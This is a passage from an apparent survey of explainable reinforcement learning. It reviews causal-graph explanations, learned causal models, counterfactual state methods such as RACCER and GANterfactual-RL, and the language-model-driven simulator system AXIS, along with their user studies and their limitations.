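It's also not entirely clear where the 3 comes from. The formal definition keeps the variables that precede the foil at their current values and simulates the ones that follow it. Building barracks does not change the number of supply depots, so neither rule turns 1 into 3. Elsewhere in the paper, Madumal and colleagues write that the comparison needs the optimal value of this variable at that moment, which presumably comes from the learned equation for supply depots. Either way, the method does not put the agent in a state with three depots to see whether it would build barracks. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a review, contrasts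 this with methods that run the alternative policy in the environment. Madumal and colleagues' method compares two chains in a causal model, so it needs no simulator but depends on the model being right.

### Do the explanations help people predict the agent?

Madumal and colleagues first checked the equations by using them to predict the agent's next action. Their program uses each equation to calculate its variable's value at the next step. It then predicts the action whose equation gives the largest change from the current value, on the assumption that a good agent will do whatever makes the most difference. With linear regression, these predictions were correct 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II. In the other five tests, all standard RL problems, accuracy ranged from about 57% in BipedalWalker, where the agent controls a two-legged robot, to 86% in CartPole, where it balances a pole on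 a cart. Neural networks took longer to train than linear regressions and were seldom much better. The prediction rule is crude, so a low score might be due to the rule rather than the equations.

In the study with people, Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 participants online and divided them evenly into four groups. Everyone watched five 15-second clips of the agent playing StarCraft II. One group received no explanations, while the others could ask "why" or "why not" about each action. A second group received "relevant variable" explanations based on a template from Khan and colleagues, for example that an action is likely to increase a certain variable. The other two groups received causal explanations with the relevant part of the graph, and one of them saw a more detailed graph with finer-grained actions. Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would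 do next. A correct answer earned two points, "I don't know" earned one and a wrong answer earned none.

| Explanations | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with the detailed graph | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so the groups without causal explanations did only slightly better. The causal group scored 2.40 points higher than the group with no explanations (p = 0.006) and 1.97 points higher than the group given relevant variables (p = 0.034), where p is the probability of a gap at least that large if the explanations made no difference. The second result is fairly imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.10 to 3.83 points. The detailed graph did not lead to significantly better scores than either alternative. When Madumal and colleagues gave no points for "I don't know",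 the averages hardly changed. Scored that way, people with causal explanations predicted about 5.5 of the eight actions correctly, compared with 4.2 for people with none.

Participants rated the causal explanations as significantly more complete, sufficiently detailed and satisfying than the relevant-variable ones. They did not report significantly better understanding, even though they made better predictions. The explanations also had no significant effect on trust, which the study measured by asking how confident people felt in the agent and how predictable, reliable and safe it seemed. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may need more interaction, or that their agent "is simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". If the agent does play badly, the lack of an effect on trust doesn't mean the explanations failed.

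These results do not show that people learned how this agent decides. Someone who learns that an army needs barracks, and that destroying buildings needs an army, can guess what any sensible player will do next. *Distal Explanations* acknowledges that structural equations model the environment and not the agent's policy. They can therefore explain why an action would be a good idea but not why the agent chose it, which makes the answers closer to what Miller calls justifications.

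### A enables B, and B causes C

The distal explanation model is meant to bring the answers closer to the policy and to include something people mention when they explain agents themselves. To find out what people mention, the researchers showed StarCraft II agents to 30 people, who received causal explanations, simpler ones or none. Each person then watched eight new clips, predicted the agent's next action and explained its behaviour in their own words. When the researchers categorised the ideas in these 240 explanations, actions and features of the game came up most often, followed by references to what the agent would do later. One participant wrote that the AI would want barracks "so that it can then train soldiers to engage in attacks". Participants may have talked about the future because they had just predicted the next action. Even people who had seen no causal explanations used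 causal language.

The psychologist Denis Hilton and colleagues use the term *opportunity chain* for a sequence in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, water from a storm makes it possible for someone to slip on ice the next day, and the slip causes an accident. Similarly, building barracks enables the agent to train soldiers, who then win battles. The *distal action* is the later action that depends most on the current one. Psychologists normally use "distal" for remote causes in the past, but here it refers to a future action.

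The new model keeps the hand-drawn graph and adds a decision tree as a surrogate for the agent's policy. The tree is trained on saved pairs of states and actions and has only as many end points as the agent has actions, which keeps it short enough to read. In one example the agent builds a supply depot, and the path through the tree tests the number of units, which is four, and the number of barracks, which is one. The system keeps only the variables on the action's causal chain. Barracks are not on the chain from supply depots to rewards, so the answer leaves them out and mentions the four units and the goal.

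This filter simplifies the answer, but it can remove a real reason, because a fact can influence a choice even if the chosen action doesn't affect that fact. The tree used the number of barracks to reach its decision, and the agent may have too.

For "why not" questions, the system looks for a small change that would make the tree choose the foil. Suppose the agent has three barracks and builds a supply depot, and the tree chooses barracks only when there are two or fewer. The system lowers the number of barracks to 1.99, just past the boundary, and confirms that the tree then chooses barracks. From the contrast between 3 and 1.99, it explains that the agent already had enough barracks. Unlike the 3 in the earlier example, this threshold comes from a model of the agent's choices, but the system still tests it on the tree, not the agent.

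A recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, predicts the distal action, the later action that the explanation will mention. It learns from sequences of the agent's states and actions. The system includes the prediction only if that action lies on the causal chain of the current one. When the question is why the agent trains a marine instead of building barracks, the original method's explanation is that the agent's goal is to have more units in order to destroy the enemy. The distal version adds that the agent has fewer than the optimal 18 units and that training a marine will enable it to attack. The network can learn only that attacks tend to follow training a marine, so the claim that training one *enables* an attack depends on the hand-drawn graph.

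The tree predicted the agent's next action better than the structural equations did in all six test problems:

| Test problem | Structural equations (best of three regressions) | Short decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 86.0% | 96.8% |
| MountainCar | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| Taxi | 74.2% | 82.4% |
| LunarLander | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| BipedalWalker | 56.9% | 68.0% |
| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 97.4% |

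This is to be expected, since the tree is trained on the agent's actions and the equations on changes in the environment. A short tree was usually about as accurate as one of unlimited size, which is more encouraging. In StarCraft II it was considerably more accurate than the unlimited tree, which reached only 86.0%.

The researchers then tested the explanations on 90 people in three scenarios built with StarCraft II: fighting an enemy, rescuing a missing unit and constructing a series of buildings with the agent. Each person saw all three scenarios, with no explanations in one, causal explanations in another and distal explanations in the third. They answered four prediction questions in each scenario.

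| Scenario | No explanations | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting | 38% correct | 50–53% correct | 60% correct |
| Rescue | 62% correct | 71% correct | 80% correct |
| Building together | 46% correct | 50% correct | 81% correct |

(The paper gives the causal score for fighting as 53% in one comparison and 50% in another.)

Distal explanations were significantly better than none in every scenario, but significantly better than causal explanations only when the person and the agent were building together. The original causal explanations did less well than the earlier study might suggest, as they were significantly better than none only in the fighting scenario, and only on one of the two statistical tests. People's ratings followed a similar pattern. In the building scenario, 42% gave distal explanations the top rating for understanding, compared with 19% for causal ones, while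 in the rescue scenario the two were about equal.

The researchers do not settle why the gain was so large when people worked with the agent. Part of the reason may be that participants in the building scenario had to choose their own next action to support the agent, instead of predicting what the agent would do. To do this, they needed to know what the agent was preparing for, and only the distal explanations included that information.

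### What the designers have to supply

Both models need someone to draw the causal graph. In *Explainable Agency in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a doctoral thesis summary, Madumal (2020) concedes that this is not always possible, especially in fully autonomous settings. For the distal model, the researchers drew graphs by hand for all their scenarios and test problems. They consider these graphs easy to check against data but accept that drawing them may become infeasible in larger domains. Saulières also identifies the hand-crafted graph as the method's shortcoming.

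The StarCraft graph has only nine variables, and the study assumed that they were related linearly, which Madumal and colleagues list as a limitation. A graph with hundreds of variables would be harder to draw, and its explanations would be too long to follow. Madumal proposes grouping variables according to how much the listener knows.

The actions must also be discrete, since each one needs its own equations. "Build barracks" is a single action, but the agent in BipedalWalker chooses continuous values for its joints, so it has infinitely many possible actions. Madumal and colleagues blame this for the model's poor accuracy in BipedalWalker.

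Nashed and Goldman (2022), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, identify another restriction, which is that the graph must have end points where the rewards lie. This is a problem even in StarCraft II, where destroying enemy units earns a reward but also protects the agent's own army and makes the next attack easier. If the graph had an arrow for that effect, destroyed units would no longer be an end point, so they would no longer count as a reward under Madumal and colleagues' definition.

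Later researchers have focused most on the hand-drawn graph. Yu and colleagues learn the graph from the agent's experience and also allow continuous actions. The more recent *CausalXRL* (2026) also uses learned graphs.

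## Can the causal model be learned, and what is it then a model of?

Madumal and colleagues' system learned its equations from data, but a person had to draw the arrows between variables. A program can also look for the arrows in the data by checking whether two variables still vary together when the others are held fixed.

Suppose the delivery robot's log covers 200 trips through the short corridor. The floor was wet on 100 of them, and the robot slipped on half of those, whether or not the yellow sign was out. It never slipped on a dry floor. The cleaners were a little careless with the sign, so the log looks like this:

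| | Sign out | No sign |
|---|---|---|
| Wet floor | 45 slips in 90 trips | 5 slips in 10 trips |
| Dry floor | 0 slips in 10 trips | 0 slips in 90 trips |
| All trips | 45 slips in 100 trips | 5 slips in 100 trips |

Across all trips, slips are nine times as common when the sign is out as when it isn't. On a wet floor, the slip rate is 50% with or without the sign, so a program that compares trips with the same floor condition draws no arrow from the sign to slipping. This comparison is possible only because the cleaners sometimes failed to put the sign out when the floor was wet.

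### Finding the arrows with independence tests

Yu and colleagues apply this idea to every variable in the agent's environment. They learn one graph for all actions, because learning a separate graph for each action would split the data into small pieces and rule out continuous actions. The graph's inputs are the current state and the action, and its outputs are the next state and outcomes such as a crash. Causes come before effects, so arrows can only run from inputs to outputs, and their direction is known in advance. For each input and output, the program tests whether the two are independent given all the other inputs, and draws an arrow if they are not.

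This graph doesn't yet show which arrows matter for which action. Yu and colleagues get that from attention, a technique that lets a neural network weight its inputs differently from case to case. For each output, a network turns the action into a list of numbers q, and each state variable i has its own learned list kᵢ. The variable's influence is

αᵢ = exp(kᵢ · q) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(kⱼ · q))

where the sum covers the state variables with an arrow to that output, and the 1 represents the action's own influence. The weights depend only on the action. Keeping the arrows whose weight exceeds a threshold therefore produces an action influence model for whatever action the agent took, including a continuous one such as the throttle setting of a lunar lander. To answer "why", the system simulates the next few steps using the learned model and the agent's policy, and keeps the paths that lead to a reward.

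Yu and colleagues tested the method in an artificial environment with known causal arrows and many misleading correlations. It identified 99.3% of the dependencies correctly, compared with 97.0% for a separate search for each action and 90.0% for attention without the independence tests. In the marine-building task from StarCraft II, the independence tests removed a false arrow from the game clock to the number of supply depots. Attention alone had given this influence a weight of about 0.78 because the agent keeps building depots as time passes.

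Leaving arrows out of the graph makes it easier to read but also removes information, so its predictions might be poor. To test this, Yu and colleagues trained agents on experience simulated by the model. In all four environments, these agents learned about as well as agents trained with dense models, in which every variable can influence every other. Yu and colleagues argue that using the same model for training and explanation keeps the explanations closer to the agent's intention. This argument has some merit because the agent learned from the model's predictions, but a separate policy network chooses the actions without using the graph.

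The learned graphs also have gaps. In the StarCraft task there is no arrow from workers to money, although workers collect the minerals that pay for everything. Yu and colleagues explain that the agent had not tried building more workers often enough to reveal the connection. In the lunar lander graph, no arrow leads to the variable for coming to rest. They again blame a lack of opportunities in the data, but conclude that resting "is not an important consideration in the agent's policy". That doesn't follow, because an agent may aim for something it seldom achieves.

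### CausalXRL: an estimated effect for every pair of features

In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller criticize action influence models for a different reason. In games where a player commands many units at once, the graph always has an arrow from "attacking units" to "enemy base", because attacking is all those units can do, so a viewer learns nothing from it. They wanted a graph that would reveal strategy. Their main example is MicroRTS, a small strategy game on a 16 × 16 grid, in which bases produce workers and barracks produce light, heavy and ranged fighting units.

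Experts first choose the features, which in MicroRTS are the numbers of each side's units of each type. The system replays the trained agent's games and stores these numbers whenever they change. Then, for every ordered pair of features, such as blue barracks and blue ranged units, it fits a model that predicts the change in the second from the first and all the others. The model adds up the outputs of many small regression trees, which are decision trees that end in a number instead of an action. From it the system estimates an effect:

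E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x] = f(1, x) − f(0, x)

Y(1) is the change in ranged units if the number of barracks is high, and Y(0) is the change if it is lower. The values of the other features are x, and the fitted model is f. By default, 0 means the average number of barracks and 1 means one standard deviation more. In the corridor log, the same calculation for the sign on a wet floor gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

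The fitted model produces a range of estimates for each effect, and the system draws an arrow if at least 97.5% of them fall on the same side of zero. A global graph pools the estimates from all stored situations. A local graph uses the feature values of a single game state and labels each arrow with the strength of the effect there. In one state, the local graph showed that more blue barracks would mean more blue ranged units, which in turn would mean fewer red heavy units. A few steps later, a ranged unit from a new barracks destroyed a red heavy unit.

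To test whether the graphs match the agent's behaviour, Zhang and colleagues added the agent's actions to the features and predicted each action from the features with arrows leading to it. They compared the results with those of a linear model and a decision tree. They also compared how long the global graph took to build with the times for PC and FCI, two standard algorithms based on independence tests.

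| Environment | Features | Accuracy: linear model | Accuracy: decision tree | Accuracy: CausalXRL | Time: PC | Time: FCI | Time: CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 1.7 s | 0.8 s | 0.1 s |
| LunarLander | 8 | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% | 12.6 s | 5.1 s | 0.3 s |
| PongDuel | 12 | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% | 23.2 s | 8.7 s | 0.5 s |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% | 20.9 s | 7.4 s | 0.5 s |

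The decision tree does better in CartPole, and CausalXRL does better in the other three environments. It's not clear that the causal graph is the reason for CausalXRL's better results. CausalXRL predicts with sums of many trees, which usually beat a single tree, and its predictors also use features that the global graph does not identify as causes. A sum of trees without any graph would have been a more informative comparison. The test covered only the moments when the local graph had an arrow leading to the action.

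The speed advantage is clear against PC and FCI, whose worst-case number of tests grows very quickly with the number of features. But Zhang and colleagues did not time Yu and colleagues' method, which tests each pair only once. At this size the saving is a matter of seconds.

Some of the arrows depend on how strict the criterion is. When Zhang and colleagues tightened it from a 90% to a 95% interval, their example graph lost five arrows, including those from red barracks to red heavy units and from blue bases to blue workers. Barracks produce heavy units in the game and bases produce workers, so someone who used the 95% graph as a guide to the game would miss two of its basic rules. Perhaps the number of these buildings varied too little for their effects to show.

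Eight experienced players of strategy games then tried the system. Each answered different multiple-choice questions about what would happen next, with and without the local graph. They got 8 of 8 right with it and 4 of 8 without it. Without the graph, they could see SHAP values, which credit each feature with a share of a prediction, and could also look back at earlier states, which they could not do with the graph. They could read some answers almost directly from the graph's arrows, such as which blue units would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units. Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory, and eight answers per condition are too few to support firm conclusions.

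The players gave the local graphs average ratings between 4.0 and 4.75 out of 5 on questions about trust. One player was puzzled by a pair of arrows showing that heavy and ranged units each reduced the other, until the experimenter helped the player see it as a trade-off in production. Both arrows disappear from the global graph with a 99% interval.

### Environment, behaviour or computation

An arrow in a learned graph can describe how the environment works, how the policy behaves or how the agent's network computes its choice. The delivery robot that learned to respond to the yellow sign needs a different arrow for each:

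| What the graph describes | A correct arrow | How an engineer could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | Water → slipping | Wet the floor without putting out the sign, and see whether the robot slips |
| The policy's behaviour | Sign → long corridor | Put the sign on a dry floor, and see which way the robot goes |
| The network's computation | A group of units that detects yellow → a lower Q-value for the short corridor | Overwrite the output of those units, and see whether the Q-value changes |

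Yu and colleagues' graph describes the environment. They prove that, under their assumptions, its arrows don't depend on which policy collected the data, so a good agent and a bad one would have the same graph. The policy enters their explanations only when the system simulates the agent's later actions. More recent systems use similar models. Islam, Barua and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Agent Interactions through their Causal Behavior and Counterfactuals*, learn a causal model of a simulated mobile phone network and use it to explain the decisions of the agent that controls it. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a causal model whose predictions of how CartPole's cart and pole move correlate with the real movements at 0.9997, but even this accuracy doesn't reveal what makes the agent push the cart left.

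Zhang and colleagues describe their graphs as surrogates for the policy's behaviour, not meant to recover the agent's internal reasoning or neural computations. This limit is sensible, but the graphs mix the agent's behaviour with the environment. The arrow from blue barracks to blue light units exists partly because the rules let barracks produce light units and partly because the agent chooses to produce them. Their conference slides for *CausalXRL* likewise describe the global graph as showing how the agent's behaviour influences the environment. One way to separate behaviour from environment would be to train a different agent for the same game and opponent and compare the graphs. Arrows that changed would reflect the agent's strategy, and the rest would probably reflect the game.

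None of these systems examines the network's computation, and behaviour alone is weak evidence about it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments whose effects involve the patient's blood pressure. The AI could have either of two internal causal models that fit everything an observer has seen. If another drug then holds the patient's blood pressure fixed, the AI would prefer the first treatment under one model and the second under the other.

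Observing an agent under many different interventions would narrow down the possible causal models. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents Richens and Everitt's theorem that if an agent chooses a nearly optimal policy after each of a wide range of changes to its environment, its choices determine an approximate causal model of whatever affects its reward. Even this model is only known to fit the agent's choices, which the network could compute in some other way.

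### The right move for the wrong reason

The video game Pong is a real case like the yellow sign. The player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the computer's paddle on the other side follows the ball. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained an agent whose policy they could read as a decision tree. The tree compared the heights of the two paddles and made little use of the ball. This worked because the height of the computer's paddle is more than 99% correlated with the height of the ball.

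When Delfosse and colleagues hid the enemy's paddle but let the enemy keep playing, the agent's score fell to the level of random play. The scores of ordinary neural network agents fell to that level too, even though their saliency maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles. After the researchers retrained the original agent without the enemy in its inputs, it could play with the enemy's paddle visible or hidden.

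A causal graph of the original agent's behaviour could mislead in the same way as a surrogate that attributes the robot's behaviour to the floor sensor when the robot responds to the sign. A graph built from only the ball and the agent's paddle would have an arrow from the ball to the agent's move and would predict nearly every move in an ordinary game, but for the wrong reason. Adding the enemy's paddle makes the right answer possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the ball and the enemy's paddle are so rarely apart that the data contain little evidence for choosing between them. High accuracy, like that in the CausalXRL table, can't rule out this mistake.

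Agents also learn shortcuts in games other than Pong. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents on about 30 variations of 17 Atari games, most of them easier than the originals. In one variation, a chicken has to cross a road where the cars stand still. Every type of agent scored significantly lower on the variations overall. Blüml and colleagues argue that when a policy is hidden in a neural network, only a change to the environment can expose such shortcuts.

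### Causes missing from the data

CausalXRL's estimates are causal effects only if nothing outside the list of features influences both members of a pair, an assumption statisticians call conditional ignorability. Without the information about the floor, the corridor log has only the row for all trips, where the sign appears to raise the chance of slipping from 5% to 45%. A program given that log would draw an arrow from the sign to the slip.

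Zhang and colleagues justify the assumption by stating that the features include all the relevant state variables. They also add the elapsed time, since two things that often happen late in a game could otherwise seem connected. In CartPole the features are the agent's whole state, so the assumption is reasonable there. In MicroRTS the agent receives 27 numbers for each of the 256 squares, while the features only count units and leave out where they are. If red units approach the blue base, the agent may build ranged units in response and may also lose workers. The graph could then have an arrow from ranged units to workers even if neither affects the other. Zhang and colleagues do not test for hidden causes of this kind.

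*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives examples in which passive observations cannot determine the best policy, however many are collected. A policy that always takes the same action in a given state causes a further problem, because the log contains no data on what other actions would have led to.

In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) avoid both problems by adding a small random shift to every action before the agent carries it out and recording the effect on the total reward. A random number generator produces the shifts, so a hidden cause can't be responsible for them. From many such runs, their method learns a summary of which states and actions, at which times, raise or lower the reward.

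The summary showed that an agent that swings a pendulum upright did better clockwise than anticlockwise, although the task is symmetrical. A second pendulum agent kept letting the pendulum tip over at the top, and the summary correctly gave the change in force that would have prevented this. In a simulation of robot table tennis, low rewards were associated with swinging the arm forward too early and with balls that bounced close to the net.

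These answers explain why a policy succeeds or fails, which is what an engineer usually wants to know. They don't explain why the agent chose its actions, because Kekić and colleagues change what the agent does, not what it perceives. Randomly nudging the delivery robot's steering could show that entering the short corridor leads to falls, but not whether the robot had been avoiding the water or the sign.

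## How can an agent answer "what if?"

A visitor who sees the delivery robot take the long corridor might ask what would have to be different for it to take the short one, or what would have happened if it had. Researchers call the answers to both questions counterfactuals, but finding them takes different experiments. A system answers the first question by changing the situation and checking what the policy does, which produces a claim about the robot, such as "Had the floor been dry, I would have taken the short corridor." It answers the second by changing the action and working out what follows. The result, such as "Had I taken the short corridor, I would have slipped," is mostly a claim about the floor.

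*Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) searches for actions that would have led to a better outcome, whereas earlier work searched for situations in which the agent would act differently. Gajcin (2025) argues in a doctoral thesis, *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, that identifying a better action doesn't explain the agent's behavior. If a self-driving car crashes and the passenger is told that it would not have crashed at a lower speed, the passenger learns that speed is dangerous, but not whether the car misjudged the distance or expected the vehicle in front to be moving faster.

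### The nearest state with a different action

To say what would change an agent's choice, a system looks for a counterfactual state, which is a state similar to the current one in which the policy picks the other action. In symbols, it solves

minimise d(s, s′) subject to π(s′) = b

where s is the current state, s′ the altered one, π the policy, b the other action and d a measure of distance. Methods for classifiers usually measure distance by how much the features change in total (proximity) or how many of them change (sparsity).

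This search can run on the trained policy itself, so it doesn't need a surrogate. If a robot responds to the yellow sign, setting its floor sensor to "dry" changes nothing, but deleting the sign makes the robot take the short corridor. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (Woods, Ryan and Alexander, 2026) makes such a search exact for ReLU networks, a common type of neural network. These networks divide all possible inputs into regions, and within a region every output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The method starts in the region of the current input and moves through neighbouring regions until it reaches one where the network picks the other action. It explores only nearby regions because their total number can in theory double with every unit in the network.

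Images are harder to alter because changes too small for a person to see can flip a network's choice, and invisible changes explain nothing. *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019) therefore trained a second network to produce altered game screens. The method changes a compressed description of the screen until the agent prefers the alternative action, then turns the description back into a picture. People rated the realism of these pictures at 4.00 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.97 for real screens and 1.93 for pictures from a cut-down version of the method. The follow-up, *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), also tried an existing method for classifiers, which returned either the original screen or one speckled with "snow".

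*GANterfactual-RL* (2023) treats the task as translation between image styles. For example, screens on which the agent moves left are one style and screens on which it fires are another. A generator learns to convert screens between styles, while a second network learns to distinguish the generated screens from real ones. Unlike the 2019 method, it needs no access to the agent's internal workings.

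### Why the state has to be reachable

A state that looks close to the current one may be impossible or take a long time to reach. Suppose the delivery robot answers, "I would take the short corridor if I were one metre to my left," because that is the smallest change that flips its choice. One metre to its left is the inside of a wall. The network still produces Q-values for that position, but the robot has never been there, so nothing in training corrected those values. The answer doesn't predict any choice the robot will ever make, and nobody can act on it. If the wall were a thin partition, that position might be in the next room, which the robot could reach only by driving for several minutes.

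Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, therefore look for a sequence of actions that leads to the counterfactual state, and score the sequence in three ways. Reachability is the number of actions it contains. Fidelity measures how likely the agent is to take them, and stochastic certainty how often the policy really does pick the other action at the end, given that chance events may intervene. The method converts Q-values into probabilities and calculates fidelity as

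F = 1 − P(a₁) · P(a₂) · … · P(aₙ)

so a lower score is better. Suppose the robot could wait at the junction for three steps while the floor dries, and its policy gives waiting a probability of 0.5 each time. Then F is 1 − 0.125 = 0.875. If the robot takes the short corridor in nine of ten simulations of the wait, the penalty for uncertainty is 0.1. RACCER adds up the three scores, with weights, and uses a tree search to find the sequence with the lowest total.

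The fidelity score rules out states that the agent could reach but never would. Gajcin and Dusparic imagine an agent that needs a red or a blue key to open a door and prefers the blue one. The explanation "I would have gone to the door if I had the red key" is true, but it suggests that the agent wants the red key.

In her thesis, Gajcin adds that explanations based on recent changes are better than those based on old ones. If a farmer asks why a system predicts a poor tomato harvest, the answer "because you didn't plant beans" changes only one feature, but the farmer made that choice at the start of the season. "More water yesterday would have helped" is more useful. She also distinguishes changes to the past from changes to the future, which psychologists have found people think about differently. The Rewind version of RACCER changes the agent's recent past, as in "Had I arrived ten minutes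 earlier, I would have taken the short corridor." The Advance version changes what the agent does next, as in "If I wait ten minutes, I will take the short corridor."

States from image-style generators do badly by these standards. When Gajcin applied a version of GANterfactual-RL to two simple grid games, a search found actions leading from the original state to the generated one less than 5% of the time. The search covered only short sequences of actions, so longer sequences may have reached some of the other states.

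Gajcin and Dusparic compared the two methods with 121 people, who watched agents trying to shoot a dragon on a grid with trees and walls in the way. Each person saw ten situations per agent, along with states in which the agent would have chopped an obstacle or fired instead, and then predicted its action in ten new situations. People who saw RACCER's states were right 76.2% of the time, and people who saw GANterfactual-RL's were right 70.9% of the time (p = 0.0185). The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much either method helped. Both groups did little better than guessing, at 53% and 59%, when asked which of two agents kept costs down and which finished fastest.

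Insisting on reachable states can also hide a fault. In the robot's building, the cleaners usually remove the sign once the floor is dry. A search through likely futures will therefore tend to find a state with a dry floor and no sign, and a visitor who hears about it will conclude that the robot was responding to the floor. A wet floor with no sign would show that the robot relies on the sign, but that state is rare. An engineer looking for shortcuts therefore has good reason to allow improbable states, though not impossible ones.

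### A comparison on a bike-sharing system

Most of these methods were developed on small games. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, tried four of them on a simulated bike-sharing network modelled on New York's. A self-adaptive system adjusts its own behaviour as conditions change. In the simulation, an agent moves bikes between five stations to prevent shortages. Its state has 38 features, such as the weather and the number of bikes at each station. The researchers chose 100 states in which the agent's best and worst actions differed greatly in value.

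| Method | Training beforehand | Time per answer | Features changed | Plausible states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | More than half a day | Under 1 millisecond | 69% | 82% |
| RACCER with tree search | None | 191 seconds | 31% | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | None | 35 seconds | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | None | 71 seconds | 59% | 100% |

A state counted as plausible if it stayed within limits such as a station's capacity. The RACCER methods always pass because they only visit states that the simulator produces. GANterfactual-RL sometimes fails because it generates numbers without checking whether they are consistent with each other, although a filter could remove the impossible results.

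None of the methods produced short answers, and even the tree search changed about 12 of the 38 features. The task was also easier than answering a "why not" question, because any change of action counted, even moving nine bikes instead of ten. This helps explain why every method found an answer for 99% of the states. Gajcin and colleagues did not test the answers on people.

Gajcin's thesis also covers "even if" answers, or semifactuals, such as "Even if the parcel were lighter, I would take the long corridor." They show that a feature doesn't matter to the choice. In a study with 90 people, her method for RL did not significantly change how well they understood the agent, compared with a method borrowed from classifiers.

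### Running the other future

A system can find out what would have happened after a different action by using a rollout, a simulated run from a chosen moment. It copies the situation at the junction into a simulator, forces the robot into the short corridor, then returns control to the policy and records the result. Van der Waa and colleagues' comparison of two futures works in much the same way. The simulator must be able to start from any moment, which many cannot do. Gajcin and colleagues had to add this ability to the bike-sharing simulator before using it.

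When chance affects the outcome, the answer is usually a probability rather than a yes or no. If robots slip on half of their trips over a wet floor, one rollout could go either way, but a hundred will contain about fifty slips. The system can then say that the robot would have had an even chance of slipping. Whether it would have slipped on that particular trip depends on details that the simulator probably doesn't contain, such as exactly where the puddles lay.

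When several agents share a space, there are far more alternatives to simulate, since any of them could have been absent or acted differently at any moment. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and Lucas, 2023) presents CEMA, a system that explains the decisions of self-driving cars. CEMA needs only a probabilistic model that can simulate the traffic, whereas Madumal and colleagues needed a causal graph drawn in advance. It simulates alternative versions of events and identifies the causes that most affected the car's decision. In a user study, people rated its explanations as highly as good ones written by other participants, and the explanations increased their trust in autonomous vehicles.

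### A language model that questions a simulator

CEMA's successor, AXIS, uses a language model to decide which alternatives to simulate. In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026) base AXIS on a psychological theory that people imagine similar situations and favour a cause if the event tends to happen with it and not without it. When a drunk driver hits a tree, people blame the drink because a sober driver would have missed the tree, while a drunk one would probably have hit something else if the tree hadn't been there.

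The language model can send the simulator four commands:

| Command | What the simulator does |
|---|---|
| add(start, goal) | Adds a vehicle with a given starting point and destination |
| remove(vehicle) | Reruns the scene without a vehicle |
| whatif(vehicle, manoeuvre, time) | Makes a vehicle carry out a manoeuvre from a given time |
| what(vehicle, time) | Reports a vehicle's state and action at a given time |

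The manoeuvres are named units such as "change lane left" or "stop", because language models handle long lists of steering and acceleration values poorly. AXIS first converts the scene into text and gives it to the language model with the user's question. In each round, the model chooses one command, the simulator runs it, and AXIS converts the result into text, including the separate parts of the car's reward, such as time to the goal and jolting. The model then drafts an explanation. It can stop when it has enough information, with a limit of ten rounds, and then writes an answer from everything it has gathered.

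The paper's main example takes place on a road with two lanes in the same direction, just before a junction. Vehicle 0, the self-driving car, is in the right lane. Vehicle 1 cuts in from the left and brakes hard to turn right, and vehicle 0 moves to the left lane. A user asks why. The language model first sends what(1, 40), which shows that vehicle 1 was moving into the right lane at that point. It then sends remove(1). With vehicle 1 gone, vehicle 0 stays in the right lane, so the lane change was a response to vehicle 1. Next, whatif(0, [follow-lane], 40) keeps vehicle 0 in its lane with vehicle 1 still present, which makes the drive less safe and less efficient. Finally, what(2, 60) shows a third vehicle giving way at the junction, which the model treats as irrelevant. The answer is that vehicle 0 changed lanes because vehicle 1's lane change had blocked its path and slowed it down.

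This short investigation covers both kinds of "what if". Removing vehicle 1 changes the situation, which tests why the car changed lanes. Keeping vehicle 0 in its lane changes the action and shows what the lane change achieved. Both tests are needed because the lane change could have been a response to vehicle 1 and still a poor choice. The case for dismissing vehicle 2 is weaker, since a vehicle that gives way may still have influenced the decision. Running remove(2) would have been the proper test.

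The simulator made a clear difference. When GPT-4.1 had only the description of the scene, it gave a reasonable-sounding explanation that missed the cause. It wrote that vehicle 1 had moved ahead, "creating space", and that vehicle 0 took the opportunity to overtake or keep up its speed.

### How well AXIS did

Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten driving scenarios, using 22 questions in total. An earlier version of the paper with the same title (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) lists all the questions. Most are "why" or "why not" questions, and four are direct "what if" questions, such as "What if vehicle 1 hadn't changed lanes right?" The cars chose their actions with planning algorithms, not policies learned by RL, but AXIS would work the same way with a trained policy because it only needs to run the policy.

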